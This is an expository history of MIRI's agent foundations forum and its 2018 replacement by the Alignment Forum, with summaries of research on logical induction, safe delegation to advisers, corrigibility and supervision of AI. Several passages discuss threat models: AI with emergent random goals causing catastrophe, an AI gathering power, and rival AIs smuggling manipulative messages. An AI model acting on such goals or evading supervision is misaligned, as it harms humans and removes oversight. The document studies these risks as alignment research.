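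One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was enthusiastic about the general area but not about the particular problems, and thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another was "not extremely impressed". A third comment was a request for natural examples in which the new method gave better probabilities than older ones. Soares admitted that the lack of examples was a weakness. His best example was that the method assigned a positive probability to the infinitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic all being true, while Demski's older method assigned zero.

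The second paper received worse reviews. An outside reviewer found several problems in the main proof but suspected that considerable effort could fix them. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. Another reviewer thought the conclusions added very little to existing knowledge because the setting was too general for useful results. Soares agreed with nearly all of that review but rejected the suggestion that a standard method, which averages experts' forecasts and gives more weight to the accurate ones, would have done as well. The paper contains an example in which a few coin tosses determine many later observations, which cause the standard method to make bad forecasts.

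Soares's main defence was that neither paper mattered much on its own. The simple methods for respecting logical relationships had turned out to be incompatible with those for learning patterns, and trying to combine them had led to *Logical Induction*, which was still unpublished when he replied.

The most important objection came from one of Open Philanthropy's advisers and also applies to *Logical Induction*. The adviser argued that a system with good long-run guarantees could still be dangerous on a limited computing budget, because the guarantees might let it be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it corrected the mistake later. A system could also miss some patterns and be perfectly safe if its uncertainty is well calibrated. The adviser wanted to know whether a particular system behaved reasonably now, and preferred work such as a recent fix for a popular learning algorithm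 that systematically overestimated how well it would do.

Soares thought such research worthwhile but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI. He believed the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make AI safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. This explains why MIRI chose the problem but does not answer the objection, since the theorems still guarantee nothing about a logical inductor's beliefs on any particular day.

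Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. In 2017 it granted $3.75 million over three years, partly because a well-regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of *Logical Induction*. This was only one reviewer's opinion, but it covered the finished result, which the 2016 reviews had not.

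## Who wrote on the forum and how its subjects widened, 2015–2018

MIRI's staff and visitors developed logical induction, but several of the forum's regular writers worked elsewhere or belonged to no institute. MIRI also had more researchers to write for the forum after it doubled its core research team in 2015, according to its *2015 in review* (2016).

| Writer | Position | Main subjects on the forum |
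|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI staff | Reflective oracles, modal UDT, utility indifference |
| Jessica Taylor | MIRI staff | Quantilizers, reflective oracles, safety of machine learning |
| Patrick LaVictoire | MIRI staff | Provability logic, introductions for newcomers |
| Nate Soares | MIRI staff, later its executive director | Decision theory, corrigibility |
| Scott Garrabrant | Visitor to MIRI in 2014, later on its staff | Logical uncertainty |
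| Abram Demski | Visitor to MIRI in 2014, later on its staff | Logical uncertainty, UDT |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Not on MIRI's full-time staff at the launch, later joined it | Proof-based decision theory |
| Stuart Armstrong | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Utility indifference, safe predictors, low-impact agents |
| Paul Christiano | At OpenAI by early 2017 | Reflective oracles, alignment of learning systems |
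| Vladimir Slepnev | No institute | UDT in provability logic |
| Vanessa Kosoy | No institute at first, later a MIRI research associate | Complexity theory, reinforcement learning |
| Alex Appel and Alex Mennen | No institute | Logical induction |

The MIRIx study groups contributed too. Evan Lloyd of the Los Angeles group presented the paper on the Benford test at AGI-16, a 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence, according to a MIRI newsletter that the Future of Life Institute republished.

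### How much people posted and replied

Nobody seems to have published a count of the forum's posts by author and year, and LessWrong's user pages now mix these posts with their authors' later writing. Two lists from March 2015 provide partial evidence. Fallenstein wrote the most posts on MIRI's launch list, and Armstrong wrote the most in the digest on control. That digest is the newest post on Fallenstein's user page, so Fallenstein, who opened the forum, apparently stopped posting there after the launch month but continued to comment.

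The ten newest posts on that page average about two comments each, with a maximum of four; two have none. Of two posts from 20 December 2015, Kosoy's has 2 comments and Taylor's, about an AI that learns human values, has 15 (GreaterWrong, 2015). Two posts that Taylor wrote about research strategy in early 2017 have 11 and 43. Some of these comments may date from after the forum closed, but strategy posts plausibly drew more discussion, since a reader can join an argument about strategy without first checking a proof.

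Some comments on the technical posts took a lot of work. One author had assumed that Peano arithmetic can prove a program's output in a number of steps proportional to its running time. Fallenstein pointed out that the obvious proof includes the program's whole memory at every step, so a program that runs for 1,000 steps may need a proof of about a million symbols or more. Another author had designed agents that could trust their successors' proofs. Fallenstein asked whether such an agent would in fact achieve its goal once it had proved that an action would do so.

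There is also no count of the newcomers who joined by submitting links. The clearest success among them is Kosoy, who submitted a post on UDT in the week of the launch. Soares and Fallenstein replied. The post relied on expectations conditional on logical facts without defining them, so Kosoy could argue about what an agent would do but not prove it. Fallenstein therefore encouraged Kosoy to build models with every part specified. Kosoy agreed, and hoped to write soon about an approach to logical uncertainty based on complexity theory, the study of how much computing time problems require.

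By 2019 MIRI was describing Kosoy as one of its research associates. The entry rules helped by bringing the post to the attention of the two people best placed to criticise it. But the post was already on LessWrong, where MIRI's researchers might have found it anyway.

### Kosoy's estimates for hard questions

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, approached uncertainty differently from Garrabrant. Someone draws a question *x* at random from a known distribution, and the answer *f*(*x*) is 1 for yes or 0 for no. Working out the answer takes too long, so the reasoner needs a fast program *P* that gives a good estimate. *P* is optimal if every other fast program *Q* satisfies

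E[(*P* − *f*)<sup>2</sup>] ≤ E[(*Q* − *f*)<sup>2</sup>] + a small error,

where "fast" means that the running time is polynomial in the length of the question, and the error shrinks as the questions get longer. An optimal estimator behaves in many ways like an ordinary expected value, even though each question has a definite answer.

An earlier version of the idea passed a form of Garrabrant's test. *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* calls a set of questions irreducible with expectation *p* if E[(*f* − *p*)*A*] is close to zero for every fast program *A* that outputs 1 for the questions it selects and 0 for the others. If a fast program selects a sizeable share of the questions, the proportion of yeses among them is therefore close to *p*. The post proves that an optimal estimator's answers to the questions in an irreducible set are also close to *p*.

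If 30% of the answers are yes, a program that always guesses 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> + 0.7 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 0.21, while one that always guesses 0.5 has an error of 0.25. To get below 0.21, a program would have to give higher guesses to questions whose answer is yes. The questions with high guesses would form a set with more than 30% yeses, and irreducibility means that no fast program can pick out such a set.

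### Why an agent that explores freely falls into traps

Kosoy then moved from estimating answers to choosing actions. The usual measure of a learning agent is its regret, the difference between its expected total reward and what the best policy for its environment would get. Any agent loses some reward while it learns. If it learns successfully, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero.

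Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which no agent can manage this by itself. In the first environment, pressing button A gives a reward of 1 every time, but a single press of button B permanently ends all rewards. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. Suppose an agent plays 10,000 rounds and begins by pressing A with probability *r*. It loses at least about 10,000 × (1 − *r*) on average in the first environment and 10,000 × *r* in the second. Whatever *r* is, one of these losses is at least 5,000, half of the reward available.

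More exploration does not help, because algorithms that try actions at random to learn their effects eventually enter every trap they encounter. Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and treating the damage from earlier episodes as given. Kosoy considered both approaches unacceptable for an agent that controls a spaceship or performs surgery, unless its designers can train it in a reliable simulation.

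Kosoy's alternative is to let the agent hand its choice in any round to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. In the first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the adviser knows the environment and the reward, and the agent knows neither. For a simple environment with *t* rounds, the agent delegates about *t*<sup>2/3</sup> of them, then repeats the action the adviser took most often. With a million rounds, it would delegate about 10,000. This works only if the adviser chooses the best action more often than any other.

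*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxes this condition but lets the agent see the reward for itself. In the 2019 paper, the adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which covers both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It then proceeds as follows:

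1. At the start of each interval, pick one hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and find the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
2. Before taking the action this policy recommends, check whether the adviser might also take it under every hypothesis that is still in the running.
3. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters a trap. Take it. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the beliefs and discard any hypothesis that has become very improbable.

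With the two buttons, neither action is safe at first, because the adviser would never press B in the first environment or A in the second. The agent therefore delegates once, without any loss. When it sees the adviser press A, it rules out the second environment and presses A by itself from then on.

An agent that always delegated could do badly. For example, if there are ten slot machines, all safe to play but only one of which pays, an adviser who picks at random meets the paper's conditions but wins only a tenth of the time. The agent has to learn to do better than the adviser without taking any risk that the adviser would not take.

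Kosoy proved that the agent's regret grows no faster than *h*<sup>3/4</sup> and the number of delegations scales as *h*<sup>1/4</sup>, where *h* is the agent's horizon, roughly the number of future rounds that matter to it. Ignoring constants, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 rounds would lose up to 1,000 units of reward, or 10%, and ask for help 10 times. With a horizon of 100 million rounds, it would lose up to 1% and ask 100 times.

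The constants are large, however. An earlier forum post, *More precise regret bound for DRL*, showed how the bound depends on the number of hypotheses, how quickly the environment settles down, and how often the adviser acts optimally. In the 2019 theorem, a guarantee for each of *N* hypotheses includes a factor of *N*<sup>3/2</sup>, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even if every other constant were 1, that guarantee would not be useful until the horizon passed a trillion rounds.

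The conditions on the adviser are also difficult to meet. One reader considered an adviser who favours better actions but takes every action with some probability. Such an adviser will eventually step into a trap, and the 2019 theorem excludes anyone with even a tiny chance of doing so, which rules out people. Another reader pointed out that advisers who are sensible in familiar surroundings may not be once the AI has changed them. If the AI is building a nuclear reactor, for example, an adviser who does not understand reactors cannot be relied on to choose safe actions. The AI could first write its plan down for the adviser, though the reader thought this was just another name for transparency. Kosoy found it interesting that the method itself might provide transparency, without a separate technique.

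Kosoy acknowledged that the model was extremely simplified. The plan was to start with as many convenient assumptions as necessary, as long as some of the core difficulty remained, and then remove them one at a time.

### Kosoy's work since then

One such assumption is that the true environment is on the agent's list of hypotheses, but the real world is too complicated to be on any list an agent could work with. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the others open. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set.

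Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 30% and 70%. One bet pays £10 if it rains, another pays £10 if it stays dry, and a third pays £4 either way. The first two each have an expected value of only £3 in the worst case, so the agent takes the third without needing a single probability of rain.

In a 2021 series, Kosoy applied the theory to "naturalized induction", a topic from MIRI's original agenda about how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. On a user page, Kosoy describes being research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at another organisation, ALTER, and a PhD student at the Technion in Israel, and says that all three roles involve the same research. An April 2025 paper on "decision-estimation theory" extends a standard method for proving regret bounds to infra-Bayesian hypotheses. GreaterWrong's *Agent Foundations* also lists a June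 2025 paper on "ambiguous online learning". Applications for Kosoy's mentorship at PIBBSS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, opened in January 2026, according to *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*.

An outsider's 2015 comment about complexity theory grew into a research programme that is still running and recruiting. Its results are still theorems about idealized learners, which differ greatly from any system that people actually train.

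### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

The forum had started with a quarrel over whether machine learning was on-topic. In 2016 MIRI published a separate research agenda for the subject, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) surveyed eight research areas and asked which design principles would keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems became more intelligent and autonomous. They focused on the difficulty of specifying the right objective and of designing a system that avoids harmful behaviour when its objective is slightly wrong.

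Several of the eight areas continued work from the forum. "Mild optimization" is the problem that quantilizers were meant to solve, "impact measures" covers Armstrong's low-impact agents, and "averting instrumental incentives" includes the shutdown problem. Others were closer to current practice, such as training a system to imitate people or helping human supervisors judge the work of a system that knows more than they do.

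Taylor led the new programme. According to the *Agent foundations* entry on Issawiki, a personal wiki, MIRI cancelled it when Taylor and LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors, left.

### Taylor's account of MIRI's argument

With two agendas, it became more pressing to explain why anyone should still work on the first. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced a post in which Taylor gave the reasons for "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for its work on decision theory, logical uncertainty and related topics. The post grew out of conversations with Soares and Owen Cotton-Barratt.

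Taylor distinguished the reasoning that a system's designers understand from the reasoning that arises inside it. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human Go players, understood its tree search and training method. They did not understand in the same way how its neural network evaluated a position. Taylor's argument concerns "consequentialist" reasoning, which means predicting what actions will lead to and planning accordingly, and "pivotal acts", which are large enough to change the world's strategic situation:

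1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. If AI development continues on its usual course, this reasoning will not be in the part that designers understand.
3. It will therefore be in a part that they do not understand.
4. Reasoning that arises in this way will probably come with a more or less random goal.
5. The first such systems will therefore have goals that conflict with human interests, with catastrophic results.

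MIRI hoped to make the argument's second step fail by finding the principles of good reasoning and building AI on them. Taylor saw other possibilities. People could do the long-range planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, though this might be much less effective. Ordinary AI methods might stay understandable enough. Or someone might find a way to align a system whose reasoning nobody understood, which was Christiano's aim.

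Taylor had described MIRI's intuition as a belief that good reasoning has a small core that matters for making AI capable. Soares corrected this point. He thought people could build very capable AI without understanding this core, and that such AI would be much harder to align. He wrote that he would "be less worried by a decent margin" if designers had to understand good reasoning first.

Cotton-Barratt doubted the first step most, because the first powerful systems might plan only within limited domains, like AlphaGo, which reasons about the consequences of moves but has no conception of the physical world. He was undecided about the fourth step, because training might push a system towards a reasonable goal. Another participant replied that the push would be weak, since systems with quite different goals would behave alike while gaining resources and skills. A third expected learned reasoning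 to overtake whatever the designers had written, but as a "pile of hacks" with no simple description, in which case there may be no core for theorists to find.

Taylor conceded that someone could accept all five steps without concluding that decision theory was the best thing to study, and that MIRI's choice of topics rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

### Christiano's disagreement with MIRI

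Taylor's other post of early 2017 compared the intuitions on each side. The views it attributed to MIRI were mainly those of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares, and Soares confirmed that the list was close to some of his main reasons.

On this view, confusing subjects often turn out to have simple principles, and researchers who don't look for them only hide their confusion. For example, a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might do well without helping anyone understand logical uncertainty any better. But programmers can explain a chess program's moves, because its search is an idealized version of human planning. MIRI wanted to be able to explain an advanced AI in this way.

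Christiano wanted to start from whatever methods made AI most capable. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are unlikely to invent better methods than everyone else, so an aligned system built on unusual principles would probably lose to its competitors. Researchers should therefore try to turn any effective technique into an equally effective aligned system and, if they fail, look for the fundamental reason. Even a clear proof of impossibility would be useful, because it would show people that they had to coordinate to avoid the dangerous systems.

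Supervision was central to the plan. A person might spend a whole day checking a decision an AI made in one second, if very few decisions needed it. If one in 100,000 did, a million decisions would require ten days of checking. The supervisor could also use other AI systems to help, so that each generation of systems would help people supervise the next.

Christiano's systems would also have the more modest aim of helping people with what they want now, including staying in control and having time to think, without needing a complete theory of human values. Taylor expected this approach to avoid some of the forum's standard problems, perhaps including decision theory, but could not rule out that they would return once someone made the idea precise.

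The two sides differed most over tasks whose answers cannot be scored quickly. Taylor counted a task as a "learning problem", which systems can train on, if people could measure a system's performance with less than about two weeks' labour. Humans also reason successfully about distant galaxies and other things they cannot check, so some simple rules of reasoning must carry over from one kind of question to another. Christiano mostly agreed that this needed theoretical work of the sort MIRI did. Taylor called that agreement "a great deal of progress", and suggested that theorists might find the rules in an impractical form, which Christiano's methods could then make efficient.

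Taylor was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach, and thought that if it failed, it would probably be because it was too ambitious. Christiano needed a method that worked on any design other people might come up with, while MIRI needed to find only one good design.

Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. Dai argued that an aligned AI will take more resources to build and protect than an AI with a simple goal, because it has to contain some representation of complicated human values or a secure channel to the people who hold them. Dai also doubted that people could work out their values without much help, since philosophers have no experiments or proofs to bring them into agreement.

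This led to a long exchange about a thought experiment in which an AI puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, gathers as much power as it can, and asks them after 100 years what it should do next. Dai objected that other AIs would attack the box, perhaps by smuggling in a manipulative message, and that nobody could define "secure" well enough to cover a century of unknown technologies. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that protecting the box should be no harder than protecting the AI's own hardware, and that the people inside only had to make some progress, because they could always ask for more time. Dai answered that an AI, unlike people in a box, can copy itself, compare the copies and move to safer hardware.

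The exchange ended without agreement. The summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview about reasons for optimism, still describes many of the disagreements with MIRI as "messy" and not yet precise. Taylor had at least identified one question, about reasoning that nobody can quickly check, on which both sides wanted the same research.

### Posting in several places

By then the forum was one of several places where the same people published. The Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, posted some of its work there. In *Launching the FRI blog*, Daniel mentions posts on both LessWrong and the forum, and a plan to continue with both. Christiano had his own blog, where Dai had already made many of the same objections.

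In 2018 a member complained in *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong* that the discussion was moving to LessWrong, where posts on AI alignment were hard to pick out. The member wanted LessWrong to let readers see only those posts. Failing that, the member wanted people to keep submitting links to the forum, as newcomers had in 2015, so that its readers would not miss what its own members wrote. Rohin Shah replied that his newsletter on alignment research already linked to nearly all such posts from both sites, though sometimes two weeks late.

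## The replacement of the forum by the Alignment Forum in 2018

For several months in 2018, LessWrong's developers and the people who ran the forum discussed building a new research site on LessWrong's software. The site they built, the Alignment Forum, replaced the old forum. It let readers see posts on AI alignment without the rest of LessWrong, as the member had wanted in *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*.

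On 10 July, Raymond Arnold (2018), one of LessWrong's developers, introduced a test version as a "semi-private forum" in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*. Arnold mentioned three problems with the old site. Parts of its design that Arnold did not specify made it hard to maintain and made it harder to bring in new researchers. The need for a Facebook account and for work already published elsewhere probably also made recruitment harder. The third problem was the site's scope, because agent foundations was only one approach to alignment and Arnold wanted researchers with different approaches to talk to each other.

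Better software could have solved the first two problems without a new forum, but the third involved a change of purpose. The launch FAQ listed several other places that published alignment research, including the blogs of OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team. The developers thought none of them suited discussion among the 50 to 100 people then working in the field.

The new site began with a closed test, followed by two months of open beta. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the launch to 29 October 2018. That day, MIRI's blog published *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, a guest post by LessWrong's lead developer, Oliver Habryka. He wrote that the site would replace the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in order to bring technical discussion of alignment together in one place. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter*, published the same day, lists posts on the old forum's subjects that had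 appeared on the new site before the official launch, including *Cooperative Oracles* and *EDT Solves 5-and-10 With Conditional Oracles*.

MIRI had built and maintained the forum for nearly four years, not "for the past two years" as Habryka said. Fallenstein had welcomed the first members on 4 November 2014, six days short of four years before Habryka's statement, and the forum had launched publicly three years and seven months before it.

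Habryka planned to shut the old site down "over the coming weeks". Nobody seems to have announced the date of the shutdown. The best estimate is November or December 2018, based only on that plan.

The launch came with three series of introductory posts, which the developers released at about one post a day. Garrabrant and Demski wrote *Embedded Agency* about MIRI's research, Christiano wrote about his own approach, and Rohin Shah of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) compiled a series on value learning, so agent foundations was now one of three subjects. One newcomer, who became interested in alignment in late 2021, started with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the site's recommended list, and found it a confusing introduction. Others complained that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained systems.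 The list appeared in a section of the site's guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, which was still online in August 2026 with these complaints underneath.

### How an outsider's comment reaches the members

Only members can post and comment freely on the Alignment Forum. It launched with between 50 and 100 members, mostly from MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the developers expected the number to grow slowly. Everything members write there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. The same account works on both sites.

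Suppose a student with no connection to these organisations finds a gap in a proof that a member has posted.

1. She cannot comment on the Alignment Forum, so she opens the copy of the post on LessWrong and comments there. Everyone can read her comment at once, and LessWrong's users can vote on it and answer it.
2. A member who finds the comment useful promotes it to the Alignment Forum. A member's reply from the Alignment Forum has the same effect.
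3. The comment now appears on both sites. It still belongs to her, and she can respond to members who discuss it.
4. She can also vote on the Alignment Forum from now on, and collect karma there.
5. If members often promote her work and vote for it, the software recommends her to the moderators as a possible member.

Under the forum's old rules, two members had to like an outsider's comment before the public could see it. On the new site, the public can read the comment on LessWrong immediately, even if every member ignores it, and one member is enough to bring it to the researchers. This removes the difficulty that had confused a newcomer in the forum's first days.

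In the July test, only an administrator could promote a comment. The launch version let more people do so, but it still worked only if members read LessWrong. During the test, someone asked whether authors would see replies posted there or mostly ignore them. One person answered that most authors would look because the two communities overlapped so much. Some authors had already told the developers that they wanted LessWrong's comments to be easier to find.

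Each post and comment has two scores. The main one on LessWrong combines the votes from both sites, and a smaller one counts the votes of people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum. For example, *Alignment Newsletter #31* (Shah, 2018) has a main score of 17 on LessWrong and a second score of 7. The Alignment Forum shows only the second score, so popularity with LessWrong's general readers gives a post no advantage there.

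### What the invited researchers wanted to read

The developers surveyed the people they had invited to the open beta and received 34 responses. One question asked how often people would like to see each kind of post if they saw one post a day. A score of 1 meant once a year, 3 meant once every month or two, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts. *Welcome & FAQ!*, the Alignment Forum's 2021 guide, gives the averages:

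| Kind of post | Average score |
|---|---|
| New theory, typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning research, typical of the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal work that may have little to do with alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
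| Technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Typical forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive | 2.2 |

The survey's respondents wanted machine-learning research almost as much as theory, which supports the decision to widen the scope. They also wanted informal arguments about research strategy, like those in Taylor's 2017 posts. The survey does not measure interest in agent foundations alone, because it grouped MIRI's theory with CHAI's.

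Respondents also rated whether the connection with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant "doesn't matter". The average was 3.7 and the median was 3, and only one person answered below 3. If all 34 answered in whole numbers, at least 17 chose exactly 3. The connection therefore discouraged almost none of the respondents. Together, they forecast that they would write about one post a day. But the developers had chosen whom to invite, and researchers who disliked LessWrong had less reason to fill in the survey.

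### Complaints during the test

On LessWrong, Alignment Forum posts and comments carried a mark, and only votes from approved people counted towards the second score. One user objected to this "explicit status stratification" and asked the developers to at least hide it from everyone else. Another imagined a future LessWrong where all users could create their own scores and filters, and the Alignment Forum would be one filter among many. The developers kept both scores at the launch. The old forum had separated members from outsiders just as sharply, but on a separate site that few LessWrong users visited.

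Other readers wondered why so many posts had appeared on a single day. The participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme had spent that day turning their ideas into posts. The organisers had not expected so many people to finish, because the same exercise had produced only about two posts the year before. Readers said the posts were hard to digest all at once and that each would have received more attention if the fellows had spread them out. The fellows commented on each other's work that day less than the organisers had hoped.

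Kosoy's complaints about LaTeX were more serious for mathematicians. Kosoy relied heavily on macros, short commands that stand for longer formulas. In the new editor, an equation that contained only macros became invisible and seemed impossible to edit. A copied equation stayed linked to the original, so a change to one also changed the other, but only once the author saved the post. Kosoy wrote that this bug "made me doubt my sanity for a moment". Users also could not search for text inside a formula.

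On the old forum, members wrote their posts as plain text with dollar signs around the formulas. Kosoy could therefore prepare an essay in a separate LaTeX program, copy it to the site with little extra work, and later reuse long passages in a paper. The new editor made this much harder, and for a few months the replacement was worse for writing mathematics than Fallenstein's minimal software, which had always handled it well. Habryka explained that some of the faults came from third-party software, and promised a plain-text editor. By the launch, authors could switch to one and paste in LaTeX without further changes.

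### The dispute over membership

The promotion system depended on people remembering to use it. In the thread *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator admitted that for a time nobody had been paying active attention to promoting posts and comments or adding members. The moderator had since reviewed some old applications and approved three or four people. The expected routes to membership were writing comments that members promoted, already being known for good alignment research, or attending an event whose participants the moderators thought should join.

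One contributor did not understand why only one of their posts was on the Alignment Forum when three others seemed more relevant. They did not know whether all the moderators had read and rejected the three or nobody had noticed them. Habryka thought it more likely that nobody had noticed them, and another moderator admitted promoting posts "pretty haphazardly". Although any member could promote a comment, only eight people could promote a post. Other members could suggest posts for promotion, and one moderator handled most of the suggestions.

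The longest complaint came in 2021 from a researcher who had co-written a review of interpretability research. According to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, the researcher applied three times and could reach the moderators only through a personal contact. The review was on the Alignment Forum, but the researcher could not answer comments there. Habryka said the commenting problem was a bug and promised to fix it that night.

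Habryka explained that applications were never meant to get a reply. The moderators kept them as information for the next round of invitations. They set a high standard for membership because members could promote other people's work, which made them more like curators than authors. Most people with posts on the Alignment Forum were not members. Almost all the researchers the developers spoke to while planning the site had said they would not take part in an open forum, because the quality of discussion on such sites was too low.

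The researcher replied that academic conferences are more open in one important respect, because anyone can submit a paper and have it judged. It had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Alignment Forum. An outsider could only post on LessWrong and hope that the post would be promoted to the Alignment Forum.

They also disagreed about the connection with LessWrong. The researcher had an academic audience and did not want the review to appear only on a site that most newcomers would take for a forum about rationality. Candidates for professorships already avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks, and the association with LessWrong might make things worse. MIRI had launched the forum partly to separate its research from LessWrong's other subjects, and the 2018 design partly reversed this. Visitors to the Alignment Forum see only alignment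 research, but outsiders have to go through LessWrong to respond.

Habryka considered the concern valid but thought the benefits of the connection to LessWrong outweighed it. It is hard to get people to check several sites regularly, and many of the researchers the developers most wanted were already reading LessWrong. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to reach a critical mass of participants, and Habryka expected the Alignment Forum would have failed too without LessWrong. Habryka did not name the earlier forums, but the old forum seems to fit the description, since many of its technical posts drew few comments.

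The researcher had also suggested a trial system. Habryka replied that queues for new submissions took moderators a lot of work and left authors waiting days for any response. In August 2021 the Alignment Forum introduced a queue anyway, in a form that avoided the long wait for a response. Under the rules in *Welcome & FAQ!*, a non-member can submit a post or comment directly. It appears on LessWrong at once, and moderators decide within three days whether to accept it on the Alignment Forum. If they reject it, they must give at least one sentence of explanation. This met the researcher's main demand, that outsiders be able to ask for a decision and hear the reason.

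By then, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. There were still only 50 to 100 members, so most contributors were outsiders whose work had been added through promotion or review. This suggests that the new system was better than the old one at showing outsiders' work to researchers, even if it was no better at making outsiders members.

Some users still thought the standard was far too high, and that it had made LessWrong the real alignment forum. Shah had reported at the launch that the site was meant to be the "single online hub" for alignment researchers. A later commenter, apparently one of the site's administrators, recalled a smaller aim, which was to have any public place at all for the discussion. The commenter said that nearly everyone in the field at that time had read the same introductory essays on LessWrong, and now rather wished there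 were another forum for the much larger field.

### How the old posts moved

Habryka and MIRI agreed to import everything on the forum and to redirect the old web addresses to the new ones. They emailed contributors to explain what would happen to their posts, and asked anyone who had not received an email to get in touch through the new site's chat window.

The old address of Fallenstein's post *Exploiting EDT*, for example, ended in `item?id=32`. It forwards browsers first to the same item number on the Alignment Forum and then to the post's new address, which contains the title and the identifier `5bd75cc58225bf0670374e7d`.

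The identifier probably also gives the time of the import. It has the same format as those produced by the database program MongoDB. In that format, according to the documentation of MongoDB, the 24 digits have three parts:

| Digits | Meaning in MongoDB | Value for *Exploiting EDT* |
|---|---|---|
| `5bd75cc5` | Seconds since the start of 1970 | 1,540,840,645 |
| `8225bf0670` | A random value for the running program | No further meaning |
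| `374e7d` | A counter that goes up by one for each new record | 3,624,573 |

The number of seconds corresponds to 29 October 2018 at 19:17:25 UTC, shortly after noon in California on the day of the launch. Neither LessWrong nor MIRI has published the time of the import, so linking it to this number is an inference. A coincidence is very unlikely, because eight such digits can represent about 4.3 billion different seconds, and only about one in 50,000 of them falls on that day.

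The counter supports the same conclusion. Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* was item 4 on the old forum, and its new identifier ends in `374e61`. *Exploiting EDT* was item 32, and its counter is 28 higher in decimal, which matches the difference between the item numbers. The import program therefore seems to have gone through the old items in order and created one record for each. If so, the old site was only a duplicate from the afternoon of the launch, and its exact closing date matters less. Anything that members added there between the import and the closure could have been left behind, but there is no sign that this happened.

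### Broken links and other losses

The forwarding later stopped working. Vivek Hebbar complained that links to the old forum were dead, which left gaps in many posts about decision theory. The LessWrong developer who had set up the forwarding guessed that something had broken in the previous few months. For *Exploiting EDT*, the first step still worked but the second did not, so readers arrived at an Alignment Forum address that still ended in `item?id=32` and led nowhere. The team repaired the forwarding by 14 October of that year, and the links worked again, including those to individual comments.

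Such faults did the most damage to the digests of March 2015, which consist mainly of links. A reader commented under the digest on corrigibility that almost all the links were dead and that the post was "pretty useless" without them. The comment may predate the repair. Another user advised searching LessWrong for the title and author of each missing post. The digest still draws readers, since several later posts link to it, including the widely read *AGI Ruin* of June 2022.

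Posts named in the digests can be hard to find by author, because the digests give authors' real names and the imported posts have their LessWrong usernames. Slepnev's post on provability logic, *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, is now listed under cousin_it (2017). A search for "Slepnev" may not find it, so searching by title is safer.

The year is wrong too. The imported post is dated 24 August 2017, but Fallenstein's comment on it was already 11 years old in 2025, and MIRI listed the article at the public launch in March 2015. The 2017 date may come from a later edit. Anyone who used the imported dates to trace who had an idea first would place Slepnev's model almost three years too late, after most of the work that built on it.

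The formulas survived better. LessWrong's copy of Slepnev's post still has its definitions, including the solution *A* = □⊥, but the formulas can disappear when someone copies text from GreaterWrong's version. Slepnev's remark that 1 + 1 = 2 does not cause 2 + 2 = 4 then contains the words "the sentence somehow 'causes' the sentence to be true". People who open the post will not notice the problem, but a search engine or a program that collects plain text may miss the mathematics.

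## Agent foundations work on the Alignment Forum, 2018–2026

In *Embedded Agency*, one of the series that opened the Alignment Forum, Demski and Garrabrant traced most of the old forum's problems to a single cause: a real agent is part of the world it acts on. They contrasted such an agent with a person playing a video game. The player is outside the game, affects it only through the controls, can keep a model of the whole game in mind, and never appears in that model. AIXI is in much the same position. An agent without these advantages has four kinds of problem:

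| Heading | Source of the difficulty | Earlier work it drew on |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | No clear boundary separates the agent from the world | Spurious counterfactuals, UDT |
| Embedded world-models | The agent is much smaller than the world it has to model | Reflective oracles, logical induction |
| Robust delegation | The agent can improve itself or build a smarter successor | Self-trust, corrigibility, quantilizers |
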